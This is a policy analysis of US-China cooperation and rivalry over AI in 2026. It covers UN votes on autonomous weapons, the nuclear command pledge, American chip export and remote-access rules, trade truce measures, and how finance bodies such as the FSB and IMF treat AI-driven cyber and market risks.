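The United Nations has dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority for one General Assembly resolution on them, but the leading military powers have often withheld their support. The United States voted for the first such resolution in 2023 but against its successor in 2025. That year it also joined Russia in opposing a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems.

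| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
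| Binding rules, Geneva, November 2026 | Reluctant | Open to a new protocol | Opposed |

The Geneva conference is the best comparison for Bessent's claim because it ended on 21 November, the day after his interview. Its 128 member states were reviewing a treaty on conventional weapons, and about 100 countries wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The conference works by consensus, and Russia led the resistance. Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that, after a night of negotiation, the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which may contain no legal obligations.

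Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates had looked for a compromise, while the Russians had not negotiated in good faith. But the United States also resisted a binding treaty and had proposed spending five years on agreeing a negotiating mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency. The agency had reported in September that American and Russian delegates had removed from a UN draft a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike. If that second-hand account is right, the United States had rejected an important part of Bessent's broad version two months before he announced it.

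The votes show that Washington became less willing to accept common rules between 2023 and 2026, while AI became more capable and more alarming. They don't prove that it would refuse limits shared with Beijing, because a state can oppose a UN treaty and still sincerely want a deal with its main rival. The Trump administration dislikes global regulation in general, and a treaty could leave careful countries worse off if it binds them while others ignore it. Other governments had similar doubts, and Antena 3 reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all preferred a non-binding agreement.

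The powers have not united behind nuclear disarmament either. In October 2026 a UN committee voted 150 to seven to adopt a Japanese-led resolution seeking the abolition of nuclear weapons. China and Russia voted against it and the United States abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### Did they promise more than their own doctrine required?

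The nuclear promise of 2024 is arguably the best case of cooperation on AI so far. It names a specific act, both governments published it, and it fits the danger it is meant to reduce. There was also no obvious trade deal behind it. Xi had little to gain from a president who was about to leave office, though for the same reason he risked little by making the promise.

The main objection is that the two states promised only what they were already doing. This is clearly true of the United States. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers at least some of the early warning and advice that the joint statement with Xi leaves out. American policy was therefore stricter than the statement, which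 required no change from Washington and so had no depth for it in Downs and colleagues' sense.

The promise was newer for China. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American commitment. China did so only six months later, which was a real change in its public position. It probably changed little in practice, because the Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces and is unlikely to want a machine to have the power to start a nuclear war. China's doctrine also rules out using nuclear weapons first, so its leaders have less need for a system that could quickly decide to attack.

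On conventional weapons, both countries' published doctrines are permissive, in different ways. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Most new ones need a special review by senior officials, but the directive exempts some defences against sudden missile attacks, such as the ship's gun in the earlier example.

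China has supported a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In papers for the Geneva talks, it described a lethal weapon that works without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, and kills indiscriminately. Its 2018 paper added that the weapon could learn to expand its functions beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China can support a new protocol without giving up the weapons it is likely to build. Its openness to a ban is therefore less impressive than it looks beside American reluctance.

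The colonel's 200 drones could be acceptable under both doctrines. The United States could accept them if it judged that he had enough control over their use, and China could if he was able to call them off. Bessent's narrow version would allow them too, since a human ordered the attack. His broad version would go well beyond either country's published doctrine if it required a human to approve each target. This is a good reason to suspect that any agreement between Trump and Xi was on the narrow version and required neither army to change its plans.

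The objection is mostly right, but a promise that is easy to keep today can become hard to keep later. The Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before incoming ones can destroy them in their silos. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might arrive in about ten minutes. If Chinese commanders came to fear that their leaders could not decide in that time, they would be tempted to automate the response, and keeping the promise would mean accepting a greater risk of losing the missiles. The United States would face the same temptation if it feared an attack on Washington that could kill the president before he gave an order.

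## Has shared fear softened the contest over chips and trade?

On 16 November 2026, six days after Treasury Secretary Bessent described his plans for AI talks with China, the US government released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of American AI chips abroad. Bessent's department had helped write it. Chips are a good test of whether fear has softened the rivalry, because both governments badly want the advantage they bring and the US government has to publish its restrictions.

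### How chip controls work

To train an AI model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The finished model also needs chips every time it answers a question or carries out a step in a task as an agent. A country with few advanced chips can still build AI, but it has to train smaller models, wait longer for results or serve fewer users.

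The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Production depends on American software and machinery, so Washington claims authority over many chips that never enter the United States. Its main tool is export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence to sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence. It normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance under "case-by-case review".

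BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

The current controls date from October 2022. Washington has expanded them since, though not steadily, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By autumn 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it wanted to use them, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

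### H200 sales, copied models and the June suspension

On 15 January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US export controls by moving some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needed a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which included the H200 but excluded the B200. A seller could ship China no more than half as many chips as it had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

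BIS justified the change as necessary for American leadership in AI and did not ask China for any safety commitment in return. Chinese companies then ordered few H200s, partly because Beijing was pressing them to buy domestic chips. This was a sensible precaution, because a company that depended on Nvidia could lose its supply whenever American policy changed. But it also suggests that easier access to older chips would not bring much Chinese cooperation on safety. In November, Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

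A company short of chips can also copy a stronger model through distillation. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than starting from nothing, because the original developer has already paid for the experiments that made the answers good. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation in the White House memo that spring.

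The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets, a broader accusation than distillation. China's commerce ministry said on 1 December that the sanctions had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The dispute is partly about money, but it also matters for safety. If Kratsios was right that the copies lack the originals' safeguards, a copy might do harm even if the American laboratory tested its own model carefully.

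In June the restrictions were extended to finished models, when foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest ones was suspended. Fear of models like Mythos could explain this, but the suspension was based on nationality. It treated foreigners as the danger, including citizens of allied countries, even though Americans could misuse the same models.

### The rule of 16 November

The November rule dealt with renting chips. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but it seemed they could legally rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's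 advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. The rule applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

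1. The supplier has to find out who will use the data centre. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre itself can be anywhere, including in an allied country.
2. The supplier then has to add up the computing power those companies will get. It needs a licence if the total is more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across several that work as a single system. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
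3. A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. If the data centre refuses to give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.
4. The duty continues after the sale. An operator that later starts renting this much computing power to a Chinese company needs permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

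Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers from other countries that train or provide models for a Chinese company. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media. The supplier must report these to BIS.

A separate requirement covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips there for any use, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

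Suppose a Malaysian company wants 2,000 H200s for a data centre in Johor. The supplier needs a licence because of the destination. If an American company owns the data centre, monthly reports are enough. But if the American owner plans to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese developer, those 800 have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, and the supplier needs a licence. If the owner planned to rent out only 700, the total would be about 11.1 million and the supplier wouldn't need one.

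A data centre that stays under the limit can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. With 750 of those chips, the training would take about five months. But the leading American laboratories now use clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and no Chinese company could match them from a data centre under the limit.

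The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of the rule. BIS claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023, for example where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

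### Fear as a reason for tighter controls

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the stated aim of the chip rule is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Johnson also sees growing concern about AI's role in hacking and the design of biological weapons behind the rule. If he is right, fear of AI has made the contest harsher, because a government that thinks a model could help build a weapon has a stronger reason to stop its rival from training one.

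Domestic politics explains the timing better. HeadTopics reported that the rule was long awaited and that Bessent had complained the week before about delays at the Commerce Department. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of undermining national security by failing to keep chips from China. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier (he later returned) in a scandal involving a former executive of a company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling. Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed political pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. His university is in Shanghai and the Chinese Communist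 Party owns the newspaper, but American reports of the quarrel between Bessent and the Commerce Department support his account.

None of this shows that the AI talks limited the controls. American media reported that Trump held back some tougher chip limits, but he gave a diplomatic reason: "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." The November rule took effect on the day he met Xi.

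### Beijing's answer

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

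Beijing passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons, was due to expire on 27 November, and the ban would have returned without any new announcement. On 24 November, Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Around the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

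China showed restraint by giving up a chance to hurt American industry, and American importers can check whether the minerals arrive. But China seems to have done this to protect the trade truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing wanted to uphold the presidents' consensus and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. He added that China still had "many options".

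On 30 November, China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, citing national security. Hours later, Washington warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The robot controls apply worldwide, so they may not have been a response to the chip rule.

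### What held in the trade war

The trade agreements look more substantial than the AI talks, but several were still proposals at the beginning of December.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Trade truce | In force until 10 January 2027, with talks on extending it |
| China's suspension of its minerals ban | In force until 27 January 2027 |
| Board of Trade, set up after the May summit | First met on 13 November, by video |
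| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | Framework agreed, details unfinished |
| New 20 percent American tariff on Chinese goods | Proposed on 25 November |
| American rule on rented chips | In force since 19 November, open to comments until 19 January 2027 |

The tariff cuts are not a finished deal. On 25 November, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was still describing exemptions on about $30 billion of Chinese goods as an offer, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also called the deal unfinished.

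The 20 percent tariff is also a smaller change than it sounds. Washington proposed it in response to what it regards as excess manufacturing capacity in China, and said it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed. But Greer said Beijing understood there would be some level of tariffs, and The Business Times described 20 percent as in line with an earlier agreement between the two governments. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told The Standard that such moves had become a pattern before every summit, and did not expect this one to derail relations.

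The truce began in October 2025, six months before Mythos alarmed both governments, so fear of that model cannot explain it. China's restrictions on rare earths and other minerals are a better explanation. China had restricted gallium and similar materials in December 2024, which many saw as retaliation for President Biden's chip controls. It added seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, and widened those restrictions in October. American tariffs on some Chinese goods had meanwhile reached 145 percent. Each country had learned how much the other could hurt it, and Trump and Xi agreed to the truce at a meeting in Busan, South Korea.

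Both leaders also had reasons at home to keep the truce. The truce committed China to buying more American soybeans and other farm products, and in Shenzhen Trump asked Xi to "do more for our farmers". The Straits Times reported that George Chen of The Asia Group thought a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after the midterm losses. Xi faces a Communist Party congress in October 2027 and wants stable relations with the United States until then, according to Wang. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told HeadTopics' sources that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington.

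Fear of AI may have made both leaders a little keener on calm relations, but none of these motives depends on it. The truce is also much easier to enforce than a limit on AI development. Factory managers notice within weeks if their rare earths don't arrive, and either government can restore a tariff at once. Each short extension of the truce renews that threat. If a laboratory broke a promise to train its models more slowly, the other country might not find out until a model was finished.

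### Do chip controls help or hurt cooperation on safety?

Supporters of the controls argue that a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying China chips and chipmaking machines would give democracies a buffer of a few years to build powerful AI more carefully. His company competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the controls, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Bessent defends the lead more as protection against dangerous Chinese models than as a chance to slow down.

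The opposing view is that the controls convince Beijing that safety talk is a trap. China's commerce ministry said on 1 December that the rental rule was meant to suppress China's AI development. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, and Alvin Wang Graylin argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that Washington should stop trying to contain China and work with it on AI instead. Chinese officials had already turned the 2024 Geneva talks towards export controls, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the November rule might affect the next round too.

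The earlier game of restraint and racing, at risks of 20 and 25 percent, shows how both sides could be partly right. If chip controls reduce the United States' loss if it is left behind from 10 to 4, it does best to hold back whatever China does, as Amodei would hope. But if the same controls double China's loss from being left behind, from 10 to 20, then holding back while the United States races leaves China 15 worse off than racing, up from 5. China should then hold back only if it thinks the chance of American restraint is above 60 percent, up from one third. It probably also trusts the United States less than it did before the controls.

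The argument for controls depends heavily on whether Americans would use their lead to slow down, and whether China could tell if they did. US government policy shows little sign of a slowdown, and Trump's line that "whoever wins SI wins" is an argument for racing even when ahead. American laboratories also compete with one another, and a longer lead over China does not reduce that pressure.

The case against the controls also has gaps. Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 in January, but official AI talks began only after Mythos had frightened both governments. Xi also called for cooperation on AI safety on the same day the rental rule took effect in November. Chinese distrust may have causes that selling more chips would not remove, such as American alliances in Asia and the dispute over Taiwan.

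The controls could even help verify an agreement to limit very large training runs. Verification would need records of who owns advanced chips, who rents them and how much computing power each customer gets. Suppliers and data centres now have to collect much of this information. But it goes only to Washington, which uses it against Chinese companies, so Beijing has no reason to help make the records more accurate.

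Evidence from the laboratories could settle part of the dispute. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens and American companies respond by testing new models for longer before release, Amodei's argument will look much stronger. If they release models just as fast, the lead is not making them more cautious. The controls may also fail to preserve the lead if Chinese chipmakers replace the chips Nvidia can't sell in China. In that case the United States would have lost Chinese trust for little benefit.

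A useful test of the claim about distrust is how Beijing acts on AI safety when chip policy changes but trade relations do not. The coming months may offer such a case, because the trade truce comes up for renewal about five weeks before data centres need licences to keep serving their existing Chinese customers. If the two governments renew the truce but Beijing drops the AI dialogue once Chinese companies lose their rented chips, the chip controls will probably be the cause.

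## Do finance officials cooperate better than leaders do?

Finance ministers and central bankers have some advantages over presidents in cooperating on AI. They meet several times a year, they can lend banks money within hours, and China belongs to most of their main bodies. They also fear a cyberattack or market crash that spreads from one country's banks to another's, which is a more specific danger than loss of human control.

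### How AI could cause a financial crisis

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries, including China, to watch for such dangers. It can recommend rules but not impose them. In November 2024 it named four main ways AI could threaten the financial system: dependence on a few suppliers, trading systems that behave alike, cyberattacks and faulty models, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*.

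By August 2026, cyberattacks had become the top concern. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI models. He called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

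Suppose a bank in Singapore and thirty others around the world buy payment software from the same company. Criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in the company's update system. One morning all the banks install an update that scrambles their payment records, and the Singapore bank disconnects its systems to limit the damage.

That day it was due to pay $300 million to a bank in Frankfurt, which had planned to use the money to pay $250 million to a bank in São Paulo. The Frankfurt bank has only $100 million in spare dollars, so the São Paulo bank receives $150 million less than it expected, even though neither bank uses the software that was attacked.

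None of these banks is bankrupt, and a loan of $150 million would let the Frankfurt bank pay on time. The European Central Bank can't create dollars, but it can get them through a swap line, a standing arrangement with the US Federal Reserve. Brazil's central bank has had such lines only temporarily, in 2008 and 2020, and China's has never had one. Banks that don't know who else installed the update may also stop lending to anyone who might have installed it.

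The thirty-one customers then have to rebuild their systems on empty machines, using backups that the attackers haven't altered. Bailey's letter called for this ability to restore systems from "bare metal", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Every other bank must decide when it is safe to reconnect to those customers.

Parts of this scenario have already happened without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, including some at banks. In November 2023 criminals attacked the New York arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, which then could not settle trades in US government bonds normally and for a time owed an American bank, BNY Mellon, $9 billion. An attack on a Chinese bank can therefore quickly cause problems in the United States. However,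 Beijing has pushed its banks to replace foreign software, which makes it less likely that one supplier's failure would hit both countries at once.

Trading systems could cause a crisis without any attack. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans, and its lenders won't let it hold shares worth more than five times its own money. If prices fall by 5 percent, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $15 million. It can now hold only $75 million of shares, so it must sell $20 million, about a fifth of its shares. Its sales push prices down further and force other funds to sell. If many funds rely on the same few AI models, they are more likely to own the same shares and to sell them at the same time.

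AI investment could also collapse. Bailey singled out the growing investments that AI companies and the largest cloud companies make in one another, according to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026). Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The deal raises the cloud company's sales and makes the laboratory look like a fast-growing business. If other investors then stop funding the laboratory, the cloud company loses a large customer and much of its investment at the same time.

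AI shares could crash even if the AI worked as intended but earned less than investors had hoped. Fear of a crash also gives finance officials a reason to resist restraint on AI. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, told leaders in Shenzhen that 2026 was the first year in which AI had noticeably affected global growth, partly offsetting the energy crisis, according to MercoPress (2026). A minister who fears a crash will want investment in the industry to continue, and a joint promise to slow AI development might itself prompt investors to sell.

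### What the finance bodies agreed in 2026

Several of the year's official financial texts mentioned AI, but mostly in general terms. The IMF's steering committee, the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), met in Washington on 17 April, the month Mythos appeared. Its statement, IMF (2026), lists three sources of systemic risk that need closer watching: AI, digital assets and non-bank financial companies. The committee had used almost the same line in October 2025, as reported in The Sun Malaysia's *IMF steering committee warns of trade tensions and AI risks*, so ministers were probably reusing the wording rather than responding to Mythos.

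The April text was also not a joint statement. Rivalry between the largest shareholders had prevented one for the eighth time, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the IMF and World Bank. Aljadaan, the Saudi finance minister and chair of the committee, instead issued *Chair's Statement Fifty-Third Meeting of the IMFC* in his own name. He wrote that the war in the Middle East had come when international cooperation was "weaker".

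The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, just after Bailey had sent them his warning. China attended but refused to join the other members' conclusions. It rejected a demand that countries end "non-market" policies that make them rely too much on exports, according to The Business Times' *G20 finance chiefs back action against trade-distorting policies; China holds out*. News.at's *G20-Finanzminister beenden Gipfel mit gemeinsamer Erklärung* (2026) reported that China was also alone in objecting to a passage on free shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Neither report mentions a Chinese objection on AI, so the rivals seem to have disagreed over trade and the Iran war.

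China may have found little to object to in the Asheville statement. The statement described AI as a technology that could transform the economy and predicted that countries adopting it responsibly and quickly would lead global prosperity, according to Progreso Hispano News' *Líderes del G20 priorizan IA y seguridad comercial* (2026). The ministers also promised to step up efforts against fraud that uses AI, a much smaller problem than the simultaneous failure of many banks, which Bailey had asked financial companies to prepare for. At a parallel meeting of business leaders and commerce ministers, the United States argued for a hands-off approach to regulating AI, The Business Times reported.

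### The argument over a name in Bangkok

The United States took a definite position on what to call AI at the October meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok. Erin Browne, the US Treasury's undersecretary for international affairs, said the country was negotiating to have the IMFC use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to CNA's *US Treasury pushes global partners to rename AI as 'super intelligence'*. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, replied that he would keep calling it artificial intelligence, according to Financial Express' *IMF urges India, US, and China to build guardrails*.

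The committee settled on the term "advanced intelligence technologies". It credited them with boosting investment and trade, but warned that their uncertain impact could worsen weaknesses in the financial system, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*. Aljadaan told Reuters that all members had agreed to the language. That would include the United States, China and Russia.

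This was better than the result in Asheville, where China had stood apart. But the warning is so general that a government could accept it without changing how it treats any bank or AI company. *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power* (2026), an opinion piece in Arab News, notes that the new term appears five times and argues that it makes regulation possible. That seems too strong. One of the five mentions gives the IMF a mandate to analyse and advise on these technologies, but the IMF has no power to regulate a bank or an AI laboratory.

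Mauricio Cárdenas, a former finance minister of Colombia, said that neither the IMF nor the World Bank had offered developing countries specific guidance on AI, according to the St Vincent Times article *Global lenders leave developing nations without answers*.

The most practical result of the Bangkok meetings was the "Bangkok Blueprint", which Thailand's central bank designed with the IMF and World Bank. Thairath describes it as a 12-point framework against digital fraud that countries can adapt over the next one to three years, with points on laws, prevention, detection, recovery and international cooperation. It could help banks guard against criminals who use AI, but no country has to adopt it. Fraud against customers is also, again, a narrower danger than an attack on a shared supplier.

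### Tests, information and access to Mythos

None of these meetings appears to have produced a joint test between the United States and China, or an agreement between them to share attack data or defensive AI tools. Bailey asked banks, markets and technology suppliers to repair flaws faster and to practise recovering from worse attacks. He also pointed out that many countries have no procedures for developing and releasing the most advanced models, InfoCom reported. The FSB put draft guidance on responsible AI adoption out for comment in June and is now studying how financial companies can safely use advanced models for defence. This preparation is useful, but it is still mostly study and advice. Bailey also wrote as chair, so China's membership of the FSB doesn't show that Beijing endorsed everything in his letter.

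US allies have gone further among themselves, including through the G7 and the Five Eyes, neither of which includes China. In April 2024, two years before Mythos, 23 financial authorities from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on banks and payment systems. In May 2026 the British Treasury, central bank and financial conduct regulator told companies to strengthen their defences against AI-related attacks. A month later the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence within months, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

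Mythos could have been the best test of whether governments would share protection, because a model that finds software flaws can help a bank fix them before an attack. But Washington limited it to American nationals. A German or Japanese bank using Mythos to check its software would have had to stop, even though a successful attack on that bank could harm American banks. Washington had reason to be cautious, since each additional user is another chance for the model to leak. Bailey still wrote that supporting the safe release of models "on a global basis" should be a priority, according to The Straits Times.

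On this record, finance officials have not done better than Trump and Xi. The two leaders at least promised something new, the incident channel, while the finance bodies mostly added AI to work they were already doing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because two economic officials, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, lead the AI talks. They have achieved more with each other than either government has through the larger meetings.

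### Bessent's absence and the Miami guest list

Bessent did not go to Bangkok. BolNews' *Finance leaders gather in Bangkok* (2026) reports that a US official cited "domestic engagements", and that Bessent also skipped a G20 meeting there, although the United States chaired the group. Arab News reported that he sent two senior officials and that Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, took the American seat on the IMFC.

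Bessent's absence is weak evidence of contempt for cooperation. Ministers often miss individual meetings, and congressional elections were approaching in the United States. Teleborsa's *Bessent assente agli incontri del FMI e della Banca mondiale* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that he might also miss a meeting of Asia-Pacific finance ministers to prepare for Trump's visit to China. If he stayed away to prepare for that visit, he put cooperation with the main rival ahead of cooperation with everyone. His absence gave other countries, whose banks an AI attack could also hit, less chance to speak to him.

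St Vincent Times reported that nearly half the delegates at the steering committee walked out when Russia's finance minister began to speak. Members would find it hard to arrange joint defences against cyberattacks with a government whose minister many of them refuse to hear.

The United States has also not invited the heads of the IMF and World Bank to the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A White House official said that only leaders of sovereign nations were invited and that international organisations are not members of the G20, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) describes the decision as part of an American effort to narrow an agenda that Washington considers unwieldy. Bessent complained in 2025 that the G20 had become "basically the G100".

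This argument has some merit. The G20 began with finance and has since taken on many other subjects. When the United States took over the presidency in December 2025, it promised to return the group to its core economic agenda, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting* (2025). But a narrower economic agenda is an odd reason to exclude the IMF, which exists to deal with financial crises. The guest list isn't especially short either, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio expected 34 countries, including 12 to 14 observers. The same rule would presumably exclude Bailey as head of the FSB, whose chair was invited to the 2025 summit.

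The practical damage may be small. Georgieva and the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, both attended the finance meeting in Asheville, and the IMF says it remains closely engaged with American officials. Relations between Washington and the two lenders have improved since early 2025, and Britain has privately indicated that it will invite both heads to its summit in 2027. Georgieva could still call finance ministers in a crisis. But the leaders in Miami will face less pressure from experts to discuss AI as a financial danger.

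### Why governments acted in 2008 and 2009

The G20 has responded much more forcefully to a common financial danger before. Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, collapsed on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world stopped trusting one another. On 8 October the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and four other central banks cut interest rates together, and China cut its rate the same day. By December the Federal Reserve had lent more than $500 billion to foreign central banks through swap lines, so that they could supply dollars to the banks in their own countries.

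G20 leaders met for the first time that November, in Washington. China had just announced a 4 trillion yuan spending programme, then worth about $586 billion. The US Congress passed one of $787 billion in February 2009. At a second summit in London in April, the leaders promised $1.1 trillion for the IMF, development banks and trade finance, although some of it was not new money. They also created the FSB out of a smaller body. China later agreed to buy up to $50 billion of IMF notes.

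These actions were expensive. American public debt rose steeply, and Chinese local governments borrowed heavily to build the roads and railways in Beijing's programme. But Downs and colleagues' question about depth applies here too, because both governments would have spent a great deal without any summit. Workers in both countries were losing their jobs, including about 20 million Chinese migrant workers by an official estimate of early 2009, and most of the money went to domestic companies. The swap lines and the larger IMF are better evidence of cooperation because they mainly helped people abroad, although they also protected American banks and exporters.

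The G20 did worse when cooperation required restraint. The leaders had promised in Washington not to raise new trade barriers for a year. By March 2009, according to the World Bank, 17 of the 20 members had introduced measures that restricted trade.

Governments acted in the financial crisis because losses already under way had settled whether the danger was real, which is still disputed for AI. The losses also removed the kind of uncertainty about a threshold that kept Barrett and Dannenberg's student groups from cooperating. In late 2008 no minister had to guess how many more bad loans the system could bear, because it had already broken, and a government that waited could see its own exports and employment fall each month.

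AI risk meets some of the conditions of 2008, but the answer depends on which financial danger one has in mind.

| Condition that helped in 2008–09 | A cyberattack using AI | A crash in AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| Large losses had begun | Not yet | Not yet |
| The main powers were losing together | Likely for a wide attack, but a rival could gain from a narrow one | Likely, though the United States is the most exposed |
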